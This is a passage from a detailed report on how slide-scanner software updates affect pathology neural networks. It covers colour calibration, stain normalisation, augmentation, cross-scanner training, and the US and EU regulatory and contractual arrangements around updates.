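Staff can then check the log and compare the affected scanner with the others. Rescanning a few recent slides from before the change is the quickest way to tell whether the cause is the scanner or the patients. If the new scores differ from the original ones by more than ordinary scan variation, the scanner or its software is the likely cause. Otherwise, staff should look at recent staining and referrals.

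The laboratory has to correct the cause, find the day the problem began, which may be well before the alarm, and review the results since then. In the hypothetical laboratory, the network would call 171 slides negative in a single day after the update, and about 17 of them would contain cancer.

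## Making images and networks less dependent on the scanner

An alarm only limits the damage from a scanner update. Laboratories and developers can also try to keep the update from changing the scores. Colour calibration and stain normalisation correct the images before the network processes them. Colour augmentation and training for agreement across scanners prepare the network for images that look different.

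### Calibrating a scanner with known colours

Colour calibration compares the known colours of a set of patches with the colours a device records for them, as Inoue and Yagi explain. For a slide scanner, the patches sit on a special glass slide. Sierra, a commercial calibration slide, has patches of a plastic-like biopolymer that holds real pathology stains at different strengths. Calibration takes four steps:

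1. The manufacturer measures the true colour of each patch with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light of each wavelength passes through.
2. The laboratory scans the slide with the same settings it uses for patients' slides.
3. Software compares the scanner's red, green and blue values with the measured colours, and estimates the relation for all the colours in between.
4. The software saves this relation as an ICC profile, and another program uses the profile to convert every later image to sRGB.

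After a scanner update, the laboratory would repeat the last three steps. In an earlier example, a new tone curve darkened a purple nucleus pixel from (148, 108, 158) to (140, 99, 151). The same curve would darken the patches, so the new profile would reverse it and recover the original amounts of light, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.35. With the old profile, the program would calculate 0.27, 0.12 and 0.32, and the nucleus would remain too dark. The patches would also show a change in the colour matrix, which may not be visible on an empty slide.

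A profile cannot undo sharpening, blur or compression, because it converts each pixel independently of its neighbours. When software sharpens the border of a nucleus, an edge pixel might fall from 100 to 90 while a pixel in the middle stays at 100. A profile that turned 90 back into 100 would also lighten every nucleus whose true value is 90. The calibration slide would not reveal the change, because sharpening does not alter evenly coloured patches. A profile also cannot correct a wrong pixel size, or restore detail where the scanner has recorded several dark shades as the same value.

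*Standardizing HER2 immunohistochemistry assessment* describes this limit in practice. A colour chart slide reduced the average colour difference between two scanners to a Delta E below 2 on antibody-stained tissue, a difference only an expert would notice. Larger differences remained in the brightest and darkest pixels because one scanner produced sharper images with more contrast.

### Prostate cancer grading with and without calibration

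The main evidence that calibration helps a network comes from Ji and colleagues, who used Sierra with the two prostate cancer systems described at the start. They trained both systems on 3,651 biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial, all scanned on an Aperio AT2, and tested them on 1,161 biopsies from three hospitals with three different Hamamatsu models. For the calibrated version, they converted both the training and the test images and retrained the systems.

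The table gives the weighted kappa between each system's grades and the pathologists' grades. Two pathologists who grade the same prostate biopsies typically reach about 0.5 to 0.8.

| Hospital | Slides | Supervised system, uncalibrated | Supervised system, calibrated | Foundation-model system, uncalibrated | Foundation-model system, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 229 | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.739 | 0.760 |
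| Aarhus | 72 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.424 | 0.459 |
| Stavanger | 860 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.547 | 0.670 |

Kappa rose in all six comparisons, but the gain was statistically significant in only three: both systems at Stavanger and the supervised system at Karolinska. At Karolinska, the foundation-model system did as well without calibration as the supervised system with it. The small gains at Aarhus may mean its images already resembled the training images. Ji and colleagues also suggest that high-grade tumours benefit most, and Aarhus had only six slides of grade 3 or higher.

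At Karolinska, calibration raised the supervised system's specificity from 81.3% to 98.7% but lowered its sensitivity from 98.7% to 95.5%. The article's running text reverses these figures, with specificity falling to 81.3%, but its results table shows the rise, as do the slide counts in the preprint of the same title by Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2023). In the preprint, calibration reduced false alarms from 14 to 1 among 75 benign slides and increased missed cancers from 2 to 7 among 154 slides with cancer.

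At Stavanger, calibration had opposite effects on the two systems. It reduced the number of cancers the supervised system missed from 121 to 24 out of 251, but increased its false alarms from 2 to 25. With the foundation-model system, missed cancers rose from 8 to 22, while false alarms fell from about 201 to 93. A laboratory that needed the highest sensitivity might therefore prefer the foundation-model system without calibration.

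The supervised system's AUC at Stavanger was about 0.98 both with and without calibration, so the network ranked the slides almost equally well either way. Most of the 121 missed cancers therefore came from a shift in scores, and moving the threshold would probably have recovered many of them. Unlike a score correction such as Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, physical calibration uses no patients' slides, so a change in cancer prevalence cannot bias it.

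Calibration does not correct differences in staining, which the three hospitals also had. It can even worsen performance if it covers only some of the images. Ji and colleagues tried the profile that Leica embeds in Aperio AT2 files, but the Hamamatsu files had no equivalent, and the systems did worse than with no correction. Converting only the training images may have made them less similar to the test images.

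The study has a commercial interest behind it, because its second author, Richard Salmon, is the founder and chief executive of PathQA, which makes Sierra and generated the scanners' profiles. The researchers have released the supervised models and code, which makes the result easier to check. Ingale and colleagues reported a similar finding after testing two networks that predict a genetic feature of tumours. Converting the images with ICC profiles gave similar or better results on slides from a scanner that was not used in training, without retraining the networks.

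### Calibration after a real update

Nobody appears to have published a test of physical colour calibration on a real scanner update. Ji and colleagues compared different scanner models, and at two of the four sites they scanned the calibration slide more than a year apart from the biopsies. Calibration helped at Karolinska despite this gap, which suggests that the scanners' colours were fairly stable. However, a calibration profile made after an update would not fit images from before it.

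A laboratory could run the missing test during a paired rescan by scanning the calibration slide under both software versions and comparing three sets of scores: old scans with the old profile, new scans with the old profile, and new scans with the new profile. If the last set matched the first, that would mean calibration cancelled the update's effect. A remaining difference would suggest a change in sharpness, compression or something else that a profile cannot correct.

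Regular scans of the calibration slide could also reveal unannounced colour changes. Each Sierra slide lasts for 100 uses or 12 months. Scanning it weekly on two scanners would use it up in just under a year, and scanning it every working day on one scanner would take about 20 weeks.

A hospital cannot simply start calibrating images for a network trained on uncalibrated ones, because converting new images to sRGB could make them less like the training images. The developers would have to retrain the network on calibrated images, or the laboratory would have to convert new images to the colours of the scanner that supplied the training set.

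### Stain normalisation

Stain normalisation adjusts an image to match the colours of a reference image, without a physical standard. The Macenko method, a widely used version, first converts each colour value $I$ to an optical density:

$$OD = -\log_{10}(I/255).$$

On this scale, the contributions of the two stains add together. Each stain has its own direction in the space of red, green and blue densities, and a pixel's position shows roughly how much of each stain it contains. The method finds the two directions from the spread of pixels, calculates the amount of each stain in every pixel, and scales these amounts to match the reference. It then redraws the image with the reference's stain colours.

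This method handles the tone-curve update well. Changing the exponent from 1/2.2 to 1/2.0 multiplies every optical density by 1.1, as if the slide contained 10% more of both stains, and the scaling step removes the difference. This would work even if nobody knew about the update. But a tumour with unusually dark nuclei also contains more of the blue-purple stain, and the same step could make those nuclei look ordinary. The method can also misestimate the stain directions on a slide with very few nuclei.

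A cycle-GAN, or CycleGAN, learns the conversion from examples. One network, $G$, redraws an image $x$ in the reference style, and another, $F$, converts it back. Two further networks learn to distinguish redrawn images from real ones, and training makes the redrawn images harder to distinguish. A third part of the training keeps

$$\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert$$

small, so that the round trip returns nearly the original image. The method doesn't need scans of the same tissue in both styles, and it can change sharpness as well as colour.

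This flexibility is also the main danger, because a cycle-GAN can alter the shape of cells or add structures that are not on the slide. Ji and colleagues found artefacts in the empty background of some images and had to mask them out. If an artefact like this appeared in the tissue, a network could misclassify it as disease, and a pathologist who looked only at the original image would not understand the error.

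They tested both methods on the supervised system, again retraining it for each one. The table gives the results at Stavanger, where 251 of the 860 slides contained cancer.

| Images | Cancers missed | False alarms | AUC | Grading kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 121 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.439 |
| Physical calibration | 24 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.619 |
| Macenko | 156 | 28 | 0.79 | 0.281 |
| Cycle-GAN | 8 | 72 | 0.98 | 0.623 |

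The fall in AUC means that the Macenko method made the model worse at separating the classes here. At Karolinska, however, the same method raised kappa from 0.354 to 0.650. The cycle-GAN reached 0.655 there, but at Aarhus it lowered kappa from 0.423 to 0.368, perhaps because it had only 30 slides to learn from. Of the three methods, only physical calibration raised kappa at every hospital, though the gain at Aarhus was too small to be certain.

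Other results are just as mixed. *NucFuseRank* (2026) tested stain normalisation on ten image collections, using networks that outline cell nuclei. Performance improved on three, fell on four and stayed about the same on three. A laboratory would therefore have to test a normalisation method on its own slides before relying on it.

A cycle-GAN trained on images made under the old software would also receive unfamiliar input after an update, and its output could be unpredictable. Ji and colleagues expect that a hospital would have to retrain and revalidate it periodically, which they consider very difficult in practice.

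*SemaNorm* (2026) describes a newer method that tries to stop normalisation from changing the tissue shown in the image. During training, it keeps the features that a pathology foundation model extracts before and after normalisation similar, which should discourage it from inventing or removing cells. However, foundation model features also contain information about the scanner, so keeping them similar could preserve some of the difference that normalisation is supposed to remove.

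### Removing colour altogether

Converting images to greyscale is a more drastic form of normalisation. Much of the structure survives in haematoxylin and eosin slides because nuclei are usually darker than the tissue around them. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods* (Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods. One of the best, called Luster, averages the highest and lowest of a pixel's three colour values.

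Luster gives the purple nucleus pixel a grey value of 133. The new colour matrix in the earlier example raised red from 148 to 159, but this only changes the grey value to 133.5. The new tone curve lowers the grey value to 125. Grey images can therefore protect a network from a change in hue, but not from a change in brightness or sharpness.

The researchers trained networks to grade the abnormality of nuclei in breast cancer on Aperio images, then tested them on Hamamatsu images of the same tissue. The best colour network's average F1 fell from 0.53 to 0.30, while the best grey network's fell from 0.49 to 0.39. Most of the grey network's advantage came from the most abnormal class, where its F1 was 0.45 and the colour network's was 0.14. That class had only 22 test images, and the two networks had different designs, so colour may not explain the whole difference.

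The gain was larger between hospitals. At a new hospital, a network that detects prostate cancer had an F1 of 0.50 with colour images and 0.78 with Luster, although the two versions were almost equal at the original hospital. Srisermphoak and colleagues deliberately left out colour augmentation and did not compare their method with stain normalisation, so grey images may help less if a network already uses either technique. They would also suit HPyloriDet poorly, because it searches for a brown stain.

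### Colour augmentation

Colour augmentation changes only the training images, so the network needs no extra processing step at the hospital. Each time a training image is used, software randomly alters its brightness, contrast, saturation or hue but keeps its label. When the same tumour patch is sometimes pinker and sometimes paler, its exact shade no longer predicts the label, so the network has to rely more on shape and texture.

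More elaborate versions make the changes more realistic. RandStainNA combines stain normalisation with random stain changes. A Fourier-based method transfers the broad variations in colour and brightness from one training image to another, leaving the fine structure in place.

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how much augmentation helps when only the scanner changes. The SCORPION dataset contains 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines from Leica, Roche, 3DHISTECH and Philips. They trained networks to outline cancer and the tissue around it, using other images from two of these scanner models. They then used the Dice coefficient to measure how closely a network's outlines of the same region matched between each pair of scanners.

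Without colour augmentation, the average agreement was 84.9%. Simple random colour changes raised it to 86.8%, the Fourier-based method to 88.1% and RandStainNA to 88.5%. Accuracy on separate labelled images hardly changed. Ingale and colleagues found that colour augmentation could also improve performance with or without ICC profiles, and that adding the profiles to augmentation did no harm.

Developers who vary the colours of training images have to guess the range of colours that the network will receive in use. If the range is too narrow, a software update can produce colours outside it, and if it is too wide, the network may learn to ignore colour that matters for the diagnosis. Varying the colours also does not prepare a network for new sharpening or compression. Developers can add random blur, noise, sharpening and compression to the training images, but they still have to choose the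 right changes and realistic strengths.

### Training for agreement across scanners

Augmentation gives the altered image the same label as the original, but does not directly require the network to give both the same result. Ryu and colleagues added that requirement in a method called SimCons. The network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}(F(x),y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}(F(x),F(x')).$$

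Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ the correct outline, $x'$ the same image with altered colours, and $F$ the network. The first term measures how much the network's outline differs from the correct one, and the second measures how much its outlines for the original and altered images differ from each other. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

| Type of augmentation | Average agreement, augmentation only | Average agreement with SimCons | Worst pair of scanners, augmentation only | Worst pair of scanners with SimCons |
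|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 86.8% | 89.6% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
| RandStainNA | 88.5% | 90.2% | 81.9% | 84.9% |
| Fourier-based | 88.1% | 90.3% | 82.0% | 85.4% |

SimCons also raised accuracy on the labelled test images, from 80.3–80.6% to 81.3–82.1%. But when $\lambda$ exceeded 0.3, agreement kept improving while accuracy declined. This can happen because agreement doesn't require correct predictions. For example, a network that labelled every pixel as background would have perfect agreement but detect no cancer.

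The labelled test images came from the same two scanner models as the training images, and the researchers used SCORPION only to measure agreement. The experiment therefore shows that outlines became more consistent on unfamiliar scanners, but not that they became more accurate there. SimCons also learns from artificial colour changes, so it doesn't cover scanner differences that the augmentation leaves out.

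ScanGen, the method in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, learns from real scans of the same tissue. The researchers, who like Ryu's team work at the company Lunit, scanned 323 lung cancers on six scanners, and on one of them at a second magnification. They wanted to predict a mutation in the gene EGFR, which helps doctors choose a drug. They left the foundation model unchanged and placed a small network, $h$, between it and the final classifier. For two tumours, $m$ and $n$, and two scanners, 1 and 2, the ScanGen loss is

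$$(1-\alpha)\,d\bigl(h(x_m^1),h(x_m^2)\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,\max\bigl(0,\;r-d(h(x_m^1),h(x_n^1))\bigr)^2.$$

The distance $d$ is zero when two sets of features point in the same direction. The first term draws together the features of the same tumour scanned on two machines. The second separates the features of two tumours scanned on the same machine until they are a distance $r$ apart. With $r=1$, two tumours at a distance of 0.4 contribute $0.6^2$, or 0.36, and at a distance of 1 or more they contribute nothing. Without the second term, $h$ could minimise the first term by giving every tumour the same features. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and values from 0.12 to 0.21 worked well.

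The full training loss is the ScanGen loss plus the usual error in predicting the mutation. The researchers used 1,144 labelled slides from public collections for the prediction error and 54 of their own tumours for the ScanGen loss. They kept another 224 of their tumours for the final test.

They measured scanner dependence by dividing the standard deviation of a tumour's six raw scores by the absolute value of their mean. ScanGen reduced this variation by 69% for the foundation model Phikon, 54% for Virchow, 34% for H-Optimus-0, 21% for UNI and 8% for GigaPath. AUC rose by 0.011 to 0.034 for all five. However, although GigaPath's scores varied less between scanners, they varied 11% more between magnifications.

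Because the measure of variation is relative, scores of 0.9 and 1.1 vary twice as much as scores of 1.9 and 2.1, although the gap is the same. A method that only moved raw scores away from zero would therefore appear to reduce scanner dependence. To judge the clinical effect, a laboratory would also need to know how many tumours changed from positive to negative between scanners.

### Fine-tuning the foundation model

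In 2026, two groups adjusted the foundation models themselves. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models and tested them with PathoROB's robustness index. Among images with similar features, the index compares matches of the same tissue class from different hospitals with matches of different classes from the same hospital. It is 1 if all these matches are of the first kind. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.72 to 0.87.

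Phikon-v2 had grouped lymph-node patches by hospital, but after fine-tuning, its groups scored 0.67 for agreement with the presence of tumour and only 0.01 for agreement with the hospital. The fine-tuning used no images from any of the five hospitals. However, the preprint, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), leaves out the training method and data, so other groups cannot reproduce the result.

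That second paper introduces an openly documented method called SPECTRA. Its training images show 46 types of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. In each training step, the model receives a patch and must find the same location among 900 patches made with a different scanner or stain. All 900 share one scanner and stain, so the model cannot use the scanner's signature to identify the match.

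The developers trained on five scanners and ten stains and tested on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the seven models found the matching patch on an unfamiliar scanner between 75% and 98% of the time. After fine-tuning, all seven did so at least 99% of the time. However, the test used the same tissue locations as the training.

SPECTRA also raised every model's average AUC over 38 other classification tasks, by 0.009 to 0.038. But score calibration worsened for four of the seven models, and accuracy on one large set of tumour images fell by about 5 percentage points. The models may have lost a shortcut that had inflated their results on those images, or useful information about the tissue. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, and they did not test diagnostic accuracy.

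If a hospital replaced its foundation model with a fine-tuned version, the developers would have to retrain the classifier that uses the model's features and choose a new threshold, because the new model would produce different features.

### Whether more scanners prepare a network for an unknown update

Training a network on several scanners seems to help it handle scanners outside the training set. In the ScanGen experiment, training on only three scanners reduced the variation across all six by 27%. The benefit grew with each added scanner and levelled off at five. The variety of scanners also mattered, since the least successful combinations most often included two similar Leica models, the Aperio AT2 and GT450.

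Hou and Huang's feature correction still worked better on scanners included in its training than on one that was left out.

A future update is likely to cause less trouble if the images it produces fall within the range of the training images. If a network was trained on images from both soft and sharp scanners, an update that sharpens moderately may produce images similar to its training images. An update with a new kind of noise reduction could remove texture in a way that no scanner in the training set did. Ji and colleagues make the same point about foundation models: the variation between laboratories and scanners is not fixed, so even a very large collection can become out of date.

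None of these experiments trained a model on images from earlier versions of a scanner's software and tested it on images from a later version. Such a test would require scans of the same slides under successive versions. Laboratories that rescan slides after updates for paired comparisons could supply these scans. They would not need many slides, since ScanGen used only 54 tumours to learn agreement across six scanners.

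## Who approves, announces and answers for an update

Several parties determine whether a laboratory learns of an update in time to test it, and none of them has all the information it needs.

| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner manufacturer | The content and timing of the update | Which networks read the images |
| Network developer | The network, its threshold and the list of supported scanners | That a hospital's scanner has changed |
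| Laboratory | Usually the installation date, and whether the network stays on | Which processing steps the update alters |
| Regulator | Which products companies may sell, and for what use | Changes that a manufacturer records only in its own files |

Suppose a manufacturer replaces its scanner's camera driver, and the new driver makes dark tones slightly darker. Its engineers find that the images meet the scanner's specifications and release the driver with a short notice to customers. In practice, such a notice can be a single sentence, as it was when Leica Biosystems announced new frame-grabber drivers for its clinical scanner.

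The hospital's IT department or the technician who runs the scanner may receive the notice of an update, and the pathologist responsible for the network may never see it. The network's developer is not necessarily a customer of the scanner manufacturer, so it may learn of the change only if someone else passes on the notice. The regulator may not hear of it either. The network could start to miss cancers even if everyone followed the rules.

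### How the FDA treats a software change

In the United States, a slide scanner usually reaches the market through a 510(k), an application that shows a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in the intended use. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a nonbinding FDA guidance, breaks the decision into four main questions. The table adds an example for each, and the first three are hypothetical.

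| Question | If the answer is yes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen security, with no other effect? | Record the decision | Closing a hole in the login software |
| Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? | Record the decision | Correcting a fault that wrote the wrong pixel size |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm, or require a new safeguard against one? | New 510(k) likely | A new tissue finder that could leave out small fragments |
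| Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance? | New 510(k) likely | Leica's 20× scanning, part of a new 510(k) |

The manufacturer answers these questions itself. If it decides against a new application, it keeps the reasoning on file and shows it to an FDA investigator on request. The guidance does not give hospitals or network developers the same access.

Manufacturers have to compare each change with the last FDA-cleared version, so that many small changes cannot add up to a large one without review. Laboratories could apply the same principle. With the tolerance of ±0.1 in the earlier example, five updates that each lowered every score by 0.04 could all pass if each were compared only with the version before it, but together they would lower sensitivity from 84% to 79%.

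The guidance also warns that a new operating system can have unintended effects on drivers and other code. For example, when Leica Biosystems moved the clinical GT 450 DX scanner to a newer version of Ubuntu, some of the patterns that hospitals use to read slide barcodes stopped working because a standard software library had become stricter. Leica asked customers to check their patterns. The same release moved the starting point of the pixel grid, but Leica's notice contains no similar advice for hospitals that run neural networks on the images. A small change in an image library could alter pixels without stopping anything, which would be harder to notice than a failed barcode.

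A more basic difficulty is that the FDA clears scanners for use by pathologists. Its summary for the GT 450 DX describes the device as an aid to pathologists reviewing and interpreting images. The technical tests cover colour, resolution, focus, tissue coverage and stitching, but do not include running a diagnostic network. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that a colour change too small for a pathologist to see does not affect the scanner's effectiveness, even if it lowers the sensitivity of someone else's network by several points.

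Scanners sold for research can also change well before their clinical versions. Leica released 20× scanning for research use in November 2023, according to CAP Today, and Leica Biosystems (2026) announced clearance of its latest clinical release 33 months later. A model developer who tests only on research scanners may therefore be using different software from hospitals.

### Why the FDA clears networks for named scanners

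The FDA ties its permission for a network to the scanners that produced the test images, because the test results apply to those images. The federal rule for whole-slide imaging systems, in the eCFR (the online edition of US regulations), requires the application to specify the system's components. A separate rule for diagnostic algorithms requires detailed labelling, performance tests, a description of the software and a risk management plan, according to ETO AGORA's summary, *21 CFR § 864.3750* (2023).

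The first pathology network with FDA authorisation, Paige Prostate, could be used only with its approved scanner, as *A comprehensive AI model development framework for consistent Gleason grading* notes. Newer products are also restricted to specific scanners. Leica's Aperio iQC DX, a network that checks for blur, air bubbles and missing tissue, works with two Leica scanners that the FDA identifies by model and clearance number.

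Those identifiers do not specify the software version. If Leica decided that a patch needed no new 510(k), the scanner would keep its model name and clearance number. The combination of scanner and network would still match the label, even if the images had changed. A laboratory therefore cannot use the list of supported scanners to judge whether an update is safe for its network.

### What a predetermined change control plan permits

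A predetermined change control plan describes future changes to a device, the tests for each change and the results required. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The legal basis for these plans dates from the end of 2022, according to *Keeping Digital Pathology Open* (Cadieux, 2026). Cadieux heads quality and regulatory affairs at Proscia, which makes software for viewing and managing slides. He writes that before such plans, adding a scanner or screen to a cleared platform typically required another 510(k) submission.

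Proscia obtained a plan of this kind for its platform, Concentriq AP-Dx, on 5 August 2026, 100 days after the FDA received the application. The FDA's online database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), marks the plan as not authorised, but this is probably a mistake, because the agency's decision summary describes the plan in detail and lets Proscia use it.

The plan covers adding scanners, image formats and screens that the FDA has already cleared. A new screen has to pass a test with the complete system. For a new scanner or format, Proscia compares images pixel by pixel. It then updates the product's labelling and lists the new equipment on its website.

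The application itself included such a comparison. For each scanner, Proscia used 30 stained slides, chose three regions on each and displayed them at two magnifications, which gave 180 pairs of images. One image in each pair came from Concentriq and the other from a viewer that the FDA had already cleared. Proscia had to meet the same CIEDE2000 limit of 3 as Leica did for its viewer. The largest result was 2.72 for the Leica scanner and 1.66 for a Hamamatsu model, according to the FDA summary.

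This comparison tests the viewer, since both programs display the same scan. If a scanner update darkened every nucleus by 3.5 on that scale, both viewers would show the darker nuclei, and the pair could still pass. The plan lists new scanners, formats and screens, but not new software on a scanner that Concentriq already supports. The platform also belongs to an FDA product category that excludes AI image analysis. Proscia's plan makes it easier to connect equipment, but it does not cover whether a diagnostic network still works. Innolitics (2025) describes a similar plan for a viewer from another company, PathAI.

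A network can have a plan too. ArteraAI Prostate estimates a patient's ten-year risk of metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. The FDA limits it to the scanners authorised with it and other cleared scanners that Artera has assessed under its plan. ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA cleared on 4 May 2026, also has a plan for adding scanners. Matching colours would be weak evidence that either product still works properly, so a sensible plan would test whether the same glass slides still give the same risk estimates, both after major software updates and on new scanners.

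### European rules

The European Union's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2022, sorts products into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). A slide scanner generally belongs to class A as a laboratory instrument, and its manufacturer declares, without an outside assessment, that it meets the rules. Software that diagnoses cancer normally belongs to class C, which requires assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body.

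The network's developer therefore needs the notified body's approval for a change that could affect safety or performance. The scanner's manufacturer has to manage changes within its own quality system, but it can alter the network's input without asking anyone outside the company.

Some networks are still sold under the older European directive. Class C networks can stay on the market until 31 December 2028 if their developers have met the deadlines for applying to a notified body and do not significantly change the network's design or purpose. A scanner update does not count as a change to the network, but retraining the network to cope with the update might count as a significant change, which gives developers a reason to hesitate.

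The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical AI that a notified body must assess. Developers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight, while hospitals will have to monitor the system and keep its logs. The act entered into force in August 2024, but as of late 2026 these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The original timetable set their start date at 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2028.

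The AI Act has a rough counterpart to the American change plan. If a developer describes a future change in its first assessment, the change need not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. This provision covers planned changes to the AI system itself, so it would not require a scanner manufacturer to announce its updates.

A new EU product liability directive covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own later update introduces. A patient would still have to link a missed diagnosis to the update, which would be difficult if the hospital had no record of the scanner's software version.

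### Networks that a laboratory builds itself

Under the European regulation, a hospital can build a network for its own patients without involving a notified body. The hospital must have a suitable quality system and review its experience with the network, and it cannot supply the network to another organisation. From the end of 2030, it will also have to explain why no equivalent commercial product meets its patients' needs. HPyloriDet was built in Geneva, and Switzerland has its own similar rules.

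The US FDA issued a rule in May 2024 that would have phased in medical device requirements for laboratory-developed tests. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the agency formally withdrew it that September. Federal laboratory law still requires a laboratory to establish the accuracy of its own test before it reports patients' results. It is less settled how far the court's reasoning exempts a laboratory's own image-reading software from device requirements.

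A laboratory that builds its own network has the practical advantage of having the developer and the user in the same place, but it has no outside company to warn it that a scanner update has caused trouble elsewhere.

### What recall notices contain

A search of FDA recall notices found none for a scanner software update that changed how images looked. The search did not cover European safety notices or MAUDE, the FDA's database of individual device-problem reports, so either source may contain a case.

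The closest match involved hardware. Leica had built three Aperio CS2 scanners, used in South Korea and the United Kingdom, with the wrong camera sensor. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Aperio CS2 CE IVD* (2019) lists possible effects on the images' appearance and on analysis algorithms as reasons for the recall, which makes it a useful precedent for manufacturers acting on a risk to algorithms.

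Software recalls have involved faults that users can see. In 2013, Omnyx recalled a viewer that displayed wrong lengths and areas under certain conditions, according to RecallCheck's *Digital Pathology System (DPS) Software version 1.1*. In 2026, after two customers complained, Roche found that version 2.5 of its navify software could show an image with the label of another specimen from the same case. A gradual loss of sensitivity is much less likely to produce a complaint, so the absence of a recall is weak evidence that updates are harmless.

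Public notices also arrive too late to serve as a warning. Roche wrote to its customers on 1 May and scheduled a corrected version for 8 May, but the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall navify Digital Pathology software* (2026) did not appear until 7 August. A neural-network developer relying on the public database would have learned of the fault three months after the hospitals did.

### Contracts and version control

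According to the FDA's summaries for the GT 450 DX and Concentriq, a qualified pathologist is responsible for the safeguards that keep interpretation valid. The pathologist cannot inspect the scanner's tone curve or focusing code, so the hospital has to obtain information about them through its contracts.

A useful contract would require written notice of every update, perhaps 30 days ahead, which should leave time for a paired rescan. The notice should name each changed component that can affect pixels, from the lamp and camera to the image-processing software. Scans of the same few slides under both versions would help more than a general assurance that image quality is unchanged. The same terms should cover remote changes to settings, such as a new ICC profile, and allow the hospital to forward the notice to the model's developer. The developer should list the scanner software versions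 it has tested.

Version locking means no new software version enters routine use until the laboratory approves it. The laboratory can apply the lock to the deep-learning model as well as the scanner. Before the model analyses a slide, a program reads the scanner's software version from the image file and withholds the score if that version is not on the approved list. An unannounced update would then visibly stop the model on the first slide scanned after it.

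This depends on accurate metadata. The DICOM standard requires whole-slide images to include the software version, but manufacturers' own formats vary. With Leica's release 1.2.4, the DICOM header can also identify the scanner by serial number, which helps a hospital with several machines. An engineer can assign a new ICC profile without changing the version number, so the program should also compare the profile with the approved one.

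A manufacturer can release an update to a few hospitals first, just as a laboratory can update one scanner first. Before installing an update, the laboratory should ask whether it can return to the old version and how long that would take. Going back may involve more than image processing. Leica Biosystems' *Aperio GT 450 DX Release 1.2.2 Patch Notice* (2024) lists a replacement for the program that exchanges messages with other systems, so a hospital that went back might also have to restore old connections.

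### Security patches

A laboratory that refuses updates for too long faces other risks. Leica Biosystems' *Network Security Vulnerability in LMS Imaging Products* (October 2020) warned of a flaw in a third-party component of the image-acquisition software for some of its microscope systems. Updates also fix ordinary errors that can harm patients. Release 1.2.2, for example, corrected a barcode fault that had filed a slide under the wrong specimen or patient.

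The best solution is for manufacturers to release security fixes separately from changes that affect images. The FDA's guidance allows this, because a manufacturer can immediately release a change that needs no 510(k) if it works independently of one that does. It is also technically feasible, as Leica Biosystems introduced an installer in 2022 that remotely delivers security patches to the research scanner's operating system. But the same release contained the new focusing algorithm and ICC profiles, so hospitals received the security improvements and the image changes together.

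Even a separate patch deserves a brief check. Leica Biosystems' *Aperio GT 450 SAM DX Software Versions 1.1 and 1.2* (2024) reports that the company tested a Windows security update with its scanner-management software and found no operating problems. The FDA's summary counts that software among the components that can affect pixels. Rescanning a few slides would also show whether the images had changed.

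When a manufacturer combines an urgent fix with image changes, a laboratory can install the update and leave the deep-learning model off during testing. A laboratory that needs the model during those few days can keep the old scanner software while it tests the update, and restrict the scanner's connections to the systems it needs for storing images.
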